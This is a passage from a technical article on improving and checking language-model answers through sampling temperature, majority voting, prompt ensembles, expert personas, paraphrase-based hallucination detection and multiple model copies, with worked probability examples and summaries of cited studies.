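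Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for a given number of attempts. It beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of the advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature depend on the number of attempts. They explain this with an example. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time at that problem's own best temperature and almost never at the other's. With 20 attempts per problem, split evenly between the two temperatures, it has a 65% chance of solving each. If a temperature in between solves both problems 6% of the time, using it for all 20 attempts raises the chance to 71%. If it solves them only 4% of the time, the chance falls to 56%. The in-between temperature works better when its success rate is more than about half of the best rate, which is usually possible because most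 questions have a wide range of good temperatures.

Neither study measures voting accuracy, but a right answer that appears twice in 1,024 attempts would almost certainly lose a vote. The model's uncertainty didn't identify such answers either. Wu and colleagues found that uncertain text was less common in right solutions than in wrong ones on easy problems, but not reliably on hard ones.

They did use votes to save computation, by stopping sampling on a question once the same answer had at least 80% of the votes at every temperature. This cut computation by roughly a quarter to a half without reducing coverage on the mathematics and programming tests. But on the belief puzzles, it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's coverage from 55% to 42%. On many of the lost questions, the model apparently gave mostly the same wrong answer at every temperature, so sampling stopped before a right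 one appeared. The puzzles are multiple choice, so some of the lost right answers would have been guesses.

### Effects on each pattern of error

The formula shows roughly how temperature affects each pattern of error. The table assumes single-token answers. In the scattered case, the most common wrong answer has 20% of the probability at temperature 1, and sixteen others have 5% each.

| Pattern at temperature 1 | What the figures show | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
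|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated error | Share of the wrong answer | 99.7% | 95% | 81% |
| Intermittent, usually right | Share of the right answer | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| Intermittent, usually wrong | Share of the right answer | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| Scattered error | Share of the commonest wrong answer | 50% | 20% | 11% |

When a model keeps making the same error, a higher temperature lets the right answer appear more often. This helps someone who can check the answers, but it doesn't change which answer wins a vote among the samples. Most real answers are longer than one token, so the text may become incoherent before the temperature is high enough to help. The direct evidence on factual errors, such as the comparison of temperatures 0.5 and 1 by Simhi and colleagues, mostly covers temperatures of 1 or less. Nobody seems to have tested whether a temperature slightly above 1 brings out the stored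 facts that did not appear in 1,000 samples at temperature 1.

For intermittent errors, lowering the temperature has much the same effect as taking a majority vote over several samples. It raises the success rate on questions that the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others. The gains from the two methods partly overlap, so a vote adds less when the temperature is already low.

A low temperature can make scattered errors look like repeated ones. Anyone using the spread of answers to detect missing facts should therefore sample at a temperature of about 1, as Farquhar and colleagues did, even if a lower temperature would be better for the final answer.

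Reasoning slips should become rarer at lower temperatures. In the earlier example of a twelve-step problem with an 8% chance of a slip at each step, 37% of solutions had no slips. If each slip is a choice between one right and one wrong token, that share rises to 91% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 12% at 1.5. Lowering the temperature makes a faulty method more common if the model already prefers it. The accuracy figures in these studies combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy at high temperatures comes from slips, or how much of the drop at low temperatures comes from the model repeating a bad method.

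## Combining answers from several prompts

A prompt ensemble combines answers to the same question from several prompts into a single answer. An early example is Ask Me Anything, a 2022 method that put each question to a model in several imperfect forms and weighted the answers by the estimated reliability of each form. Changing the prompt can remove an error that the prompt caused, which sampling the same prompt again can't do. But repeated sampling also removes some errors and takes less work, so a fair test compares the ensemble with the same number of answers from one good prompt.

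### Building the set of prompts

| What changes | Example | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "What year did the bridge open?" or "The bridge opened in which year?" | Checking that the meaning stays the same |
| Format | Plain text or JSON | Making sure the scoring program can read every form |
| Order of options | 1913 listed first or last | Almost none |
| Worked examples | Different solved questions before this one | Finding or generating solved questions |
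| Instructions | "Answer directly" or "List what you know about the bridge first" | Testing, because some instructions make answers worse |

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most research varies the worked examples, and that a model can also write the examples or prompts. Combining answers assumes that different prompts lead to different outputs, and the gain can be modest when they don't.

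The way the prompts differ affects what their combined answers reveal. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a four-option question and always picks the first option. It would give the same answer to every paraphrase of the question, which would look like knowledge or a repeated error. Rotating the options through all four positions would give each option one vote, and the tie would show that the model was guessing.

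### Merging the answers

Majority voting needs only a way to tell when two answers match. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced voting over reasoning samples, also describes weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it, though Minerva's results suggest that these probabilities are a poor guide to correctness.

Long answers need another step. *PoTRE* (2026) counts exact matches on tests with short answers. On a finance test with free-form answers, it instead uses another model call to find the most common answer among all the candidates, allowing for rounding and small differences in format. This call requires a long prompt, and the model may choose the answer it judges correct instead of the most common one.

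A program can also merge the prompts while the model is still writing. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) has a second model rephrase the prompt, runs the main model on every version, and draws each token from the combined probabilities:

combined probability of a token ∝ (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

P₁ to Pₙ are the token's probabilities under the n versions. Suppose the only candidates are 1931 and 1913, and three wordings give 1931 probabilities of 70%, 70% and 1%. A majority vote over the most likely answer for each wording would choose 1931. The formula gives 1931 only 28%, and a plain average gives it 47%, because the model's near-certainty under one wording outweighs its moderate confidence under the other two. The method takes about as much computation as generating n answers and requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It also produces a single answer,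 so the user can't see how the answers would have differed between wordings. That paper uses the method to make replies to similar prompts more alike, rather than more accurate.

Weighting votes by reliability requires an estimate of each prompt's accuracy, w. If the votes were independent and each prompt's accuracy were the same on every question, the best weight for a two-answer question would be ln(w/(1 − w)). A prompt that is right 70% of the time would get about twice the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, and a prompt at 50% would get none. Estimating w requires questions with known answers, and with 100 of them the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so small differences between prompts are hard to measure. Weighting also doesn't help on questions that the usually reliable prompts get wrong.

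Finally, a selector can pick one answer or one prompt instead of counting votes. For code, a program that runs tests is good at selecting answers. Choosing the best prompt before seeing the answers is much harder, as research on personas shows.

### The same number of answers from one prompt

Suppose a question has a prompt variance of 0.04 and a sampling variance of 0.16. The average of 20 answers to one prompt has a variance of 0.04 + 0.16/20, or 0.048. The average of two answers to each of ten prompts has a variance of 0.04/10 + 0.16/20, or 0.012, for the same number of calls.

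These figures fit a question that the model answers correctly 92% of the time with half the wordings and 52% of the time with the other half. If there are two possible answers, a vote over 20 answers to a randomly chosen wording is right about 79% of the time. A vote over two answers to each of ten wordings is right about 97% of the time. A vote over 20 answers to one of the better wordings is right almost every time, so on this question, combining wordings helps only when the alternative is to use one of the worse wordings.

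Combining answers from several prompts can beat the best single prompt when the prompts fail on different questions. If three prompts each always fail on a different tenth of the questions and always answer the rest correctly, each scores 90%, even with repeated sampling, while a vote over the three scores 100%. If all three fail on the same tenth, the vote also scores 90%. An improvement over a single answer or a mediocre default prompt doesn't show that the prompts fail on different questions, because voting over repeated samples from one prompt or choosing a better prompt might have produced the same improvement.

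Weak prompts can cancel the gain. The next table is based on two answers from each of ten prompts, again for a question with two possible answers. Good prompts are right 70% of the time and weak ones 30%.

| Weak prompts among the ten | Average answer right | Vote over 20 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 97% |
| 2 | 62% | 87% |
| 4 | 54% | 65% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |

When four of the ten prompts are weak, the vote over 20 answers does worse than a single answer to a good prompt. The variance of the average, given this fixed list of prompts, is 0.0105 in every row, so a low variance doesn't reveal the problem. A prompt that produces unreadable replies does less harm than one that produces wrong ones, because its votes drop out. If two of the ten prompts yielded nothing readable, the vote over the other 16 answers would still be right about 95% of the time.

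### Twelve checks of one proof

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, ran the fair comparison on a task in which a model judges whether a written solution to an Olympiad-level problem is correct. Human graders supplied the right verdicts. The main score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs the model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects.

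A published prompt that requires strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Smaller models more often accepted flawed proofs, sometimes repeating the flawed reasoning and sometimes supplying a missing argument without reporting the gap.

The researchers used Claude Code, a programming agent, to write prompts aimed at these faults. One prompt uses the model's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs real repairs. With twelve such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs under at least one prompt. With the strictest prompt alone, it found the right error in 108.

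However, rejecting a proof whenever any prompt rejects it would also reject many correct proofs. If each of twelve prompts wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, 72% of correct proofs would be rejected by at least one prompt, but only 0.4% by five or more. A second search therefore looked for prompts and a voting threshold together. The final ensemble makes twelve calls, five with the same general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

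Combining the answers from twelve varied prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs to 85.2%, from 75.5% for a single call with the best of three published prompts. The share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt twelve times and chose the voting threshold that worked best in hindsight. The varied prompts still did better on both measures for the two models tested. Merging all twelve sets of instructions into one long prompt did no better than the ordinary prompt.

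Choosing the threshold in hindsight favors the repeated prompt, which makes the ensemble's advantage more convincing. But the ensemble's prompts came from a search on labelled proofs, and if the repeated prompt was one of the published ones, some of the gap reflects better prompts rather than more varied ones. The researchers report the comparison only in a graph, so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

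One proposed explanation for the steadier verdicts is that the varied prompts' votes are less correlated. A simpler explanation may be enough. If each of twelve calls accepts a proof two times in three, the number of acceptances will vary around eight, and three runs will reach the same verdict only about 30% of the time. If eight prompts always accept the proof and four always reject it, the average is the same but the verdict never changes. Prompts that differ sharply in this way make the total more stable, whether or not the verdict is right.

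With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B still accepted 14% of the flawed proofs in the main test set, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It's unclear how far the result extends to factual recall. A model can check a proof for several different faults, and the evidence is in the prompt, whereas ten wordings of a question about a bridge's date all depend on the same stored year. When Kohli's panel labelled pairs of sentences, changing the prompt left the effective number of votes about the same.

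*RM-PoT* (2025) uses a design that would settle this for other tasks. It has a model reword a math problem several ways and keeps the total number of solutions fixed as the number of rewordings grows. Any change in the vote's accuracy therefore comes from how the solutions are divided among the rewordings.

### Expert personas

Many people start prompts with a role, such as "You are an expert in biology." *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy compared with giving no role, and some reduced it.

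Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, but this requires knowing the right answers. Luck could also produce such a gain, since a model that made a new random guess under each of 162 roles would almost certainly pick the right one of four options at least once. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role automatically, but their predictions were often no better than random selection.

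Later studies disagree about whether personas do harm. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report 71.6% on MMLU without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona triggers the model's instruction-following behavior at the expense of recall, but they didn't test this directly. (This is a different group from Hu, Tong and colleagues, who wrote the car-wash questions.)

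*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found less damage. Across nine open models and 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The largest Llama model improved significantly on 37% of tasks with moderately specialized experts. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks with highly specialized experts and improved on half as many. Gemma 2 27B also wrote the specialized personas for all nine models after reading each question, so a label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" may have been partly a hint about which method to use.

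Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The researchers score each model by its worst result among several names or colors. This exaggerates the typical effect, because the lowest of a dozen noisy scores will usually fall below the baseline. The result still shows how a harmless-looking variation can add a weak prompt to an ensemble.

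Quality ratings can also make personas look more useful for factual questions than they are. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a general expert role scored 4.39 on advisory questions, versus 4.38 without a role, and 4.33 on questions about concepts, versus 4.44. These differences are small, and the scores measure how good the answers seem rather than how often they are right.

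Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. The personas changed the models' behavior more than the paraphrases did on every dataset. As with any other prompt change, this extra variation helps a vote if the personas fail on different questions and hurts it if enough of them push the model toward the same wrong answer. The average accuracies above don't show which happens.

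### What paraphrases add to repeated samples

Researchers also use several prompts to detect errors instead of correcting them. In principle, paraphrasing a prompt should catch errors that repeated sampling misses, because an answer that is the same in every sample from one prompt may change when the prompt is reworded.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by extending semantic entropy in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. They write three paraphrases of a question, discard any that are too close to the original or too far from it, and sample eight answers to each at temperature 0.8. They then group all 24 answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. They also changed the method of grouping, so the fairest comparison is between their results with and without paraphrases under the new grouping. The table gives the AUROC for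 detecting wrong answers.

| Questions | Model | Without paraphrases | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD, no passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| SQuAD with the passage | Llama 3 8B | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with the passage | Qwen3 14B | 0.706 | 0.705 |

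Paraphrasing raised AUROC by about 0.05 for Qwen when it had to answer from memory and made almost no difference for Llama. When the prompt included the passage containing the answer, paraphrasing didn't help either model. With the older method of grouping, paraphrasing lowered AUROC in three of the six cases.

Even the gains for Qwen are uncertain. Each test has 500 questions, so the standard error of an AUROC is probably around 0.02. The researchers don't say how many samples they used without paraphrases, and if there were fewer than 24, some of the improvement may come from having more answers. Rewording can also make a detector worse, because some right answers change with the wording and then look suspicious. Tong and colleagues report that most of their improvement came from the new grouping.

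Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, also samples several answers to each of several paraphrases, but measures how far the topics of the answers depart from those of the prompts. To find these topics, the method groups sentences from the prompts and answers together. An earlier method, MetaQA, compares the original answer with the answer to one altered prompt, whereas Halperin's uses the full distribution of sampled answers.

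Halperin calls the target "confabulation" in a third sense, meaning an answer that is wrong and arbitrary relative to the text the user supplied. This suits a model summarizing a report, where a new topic in the summary may be invented. It suits the bridge question poorly because "The bridge opened in 1913" and "The bridge opened in 1931" cover the same topic and would probably be put in the same group.

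### Copies of one model acting as agents

Some software runs several copies of a model as agents, often giving each a different role, and has them compare conclusions. The copies share their weights, so different prompts can keep them from all making the same error in some cases but not in others.

| Cause of the error | Copies with the same prompt | Copies with different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A particular wording or format | Mostly wrong together | Split, and a vote may be right |
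| A random slip in reasoning | Split, and a vote is often right | Much the same |
| A missing fact with many plausible answers | Different wrong answers | Different wrong answers |
| A guess that follows the order of the options | Wrong together | Split if the order changes |
| A faulty method | Mostly wrong together | Split if an instruction changes the method |
| A false fact in the weights | Wrong together | Wrong together |

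The gain from combining copies depends on the mix of these errors, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. In the tests by Ganesh and colleagues, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35% on the medical questions, but reordering the options changed the answer on 61% of the questions for Llama2 and only 31% for Llama3. Copies of Llama3 with reordered options would therefore all give the same answer on more than two thirds of the questions, including many that they all got wrong.

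Varied prompts help less when copies of a model read one another's answers before giving their own. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) compares this to research on human crowds, where social influence makes opinions more alike and group estimates worse. A simple precaution is to collect every copy's answer before any of them sees the others.

That study also took questions that the models had failed at a temperature near zero and drew five new answers to each at temperature 0.7. A right answer appeared among the five for 33.2% of the questions and won the vote on 23.2%. Pooling five answers from each of three models raised the share of questions with a right answer to 46.4%. This isn't a fair comparison with one model, because the pool has three times as many answers. Questions chosen because a model failed them once will also often look easier on a second try. Even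 so, the results suggest that different models can supply facts that one set of weights lacks, although their errors overlap too.

Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging several attempts is impractical when an agent acting in the world can't return to its starting state. Ten copies of the agent can each propose a way to change a database and then vote, but they can't each make the change and compare the results unless each has a separate copy of the database. Without separate copies, they have to vote before any of them acts.

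### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between prompts can identify answers that need checking, even when the vote is wrong. In the earlier 100-question example, the model always gets 60 questions right, makes repeated errors on 15 and scattered errors on 10, gets another ten right 70% of the time, and gets the remaining five right 30% of the time. Suppose ten prompts supply one answer each, and a program flags any question on which they don't all agree.

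| | Questions | Right by vote | Wrong by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | about 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Flagged | about 25 | about 9.5 | about 15.5 |

The flag catches all the scattered errors and almost all the questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Accepting only the unflagged answers raises accuracy from about 70% to 80%. This method can't raise it further, because the 15 repeated errors look exactly like the 60 right answers. Those errors would stay unflagged even after collecting a thousand more answers.

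Agreement across prompts is still better evidence than agreement across samples of one prompt, because an error caused by one wording is unlikely to appear with the others. For misconceptions that appear with every wording, Ganesh and colleagues recommend checking facts against outside sources. These checks have to include some answers on which every prompt agrees.
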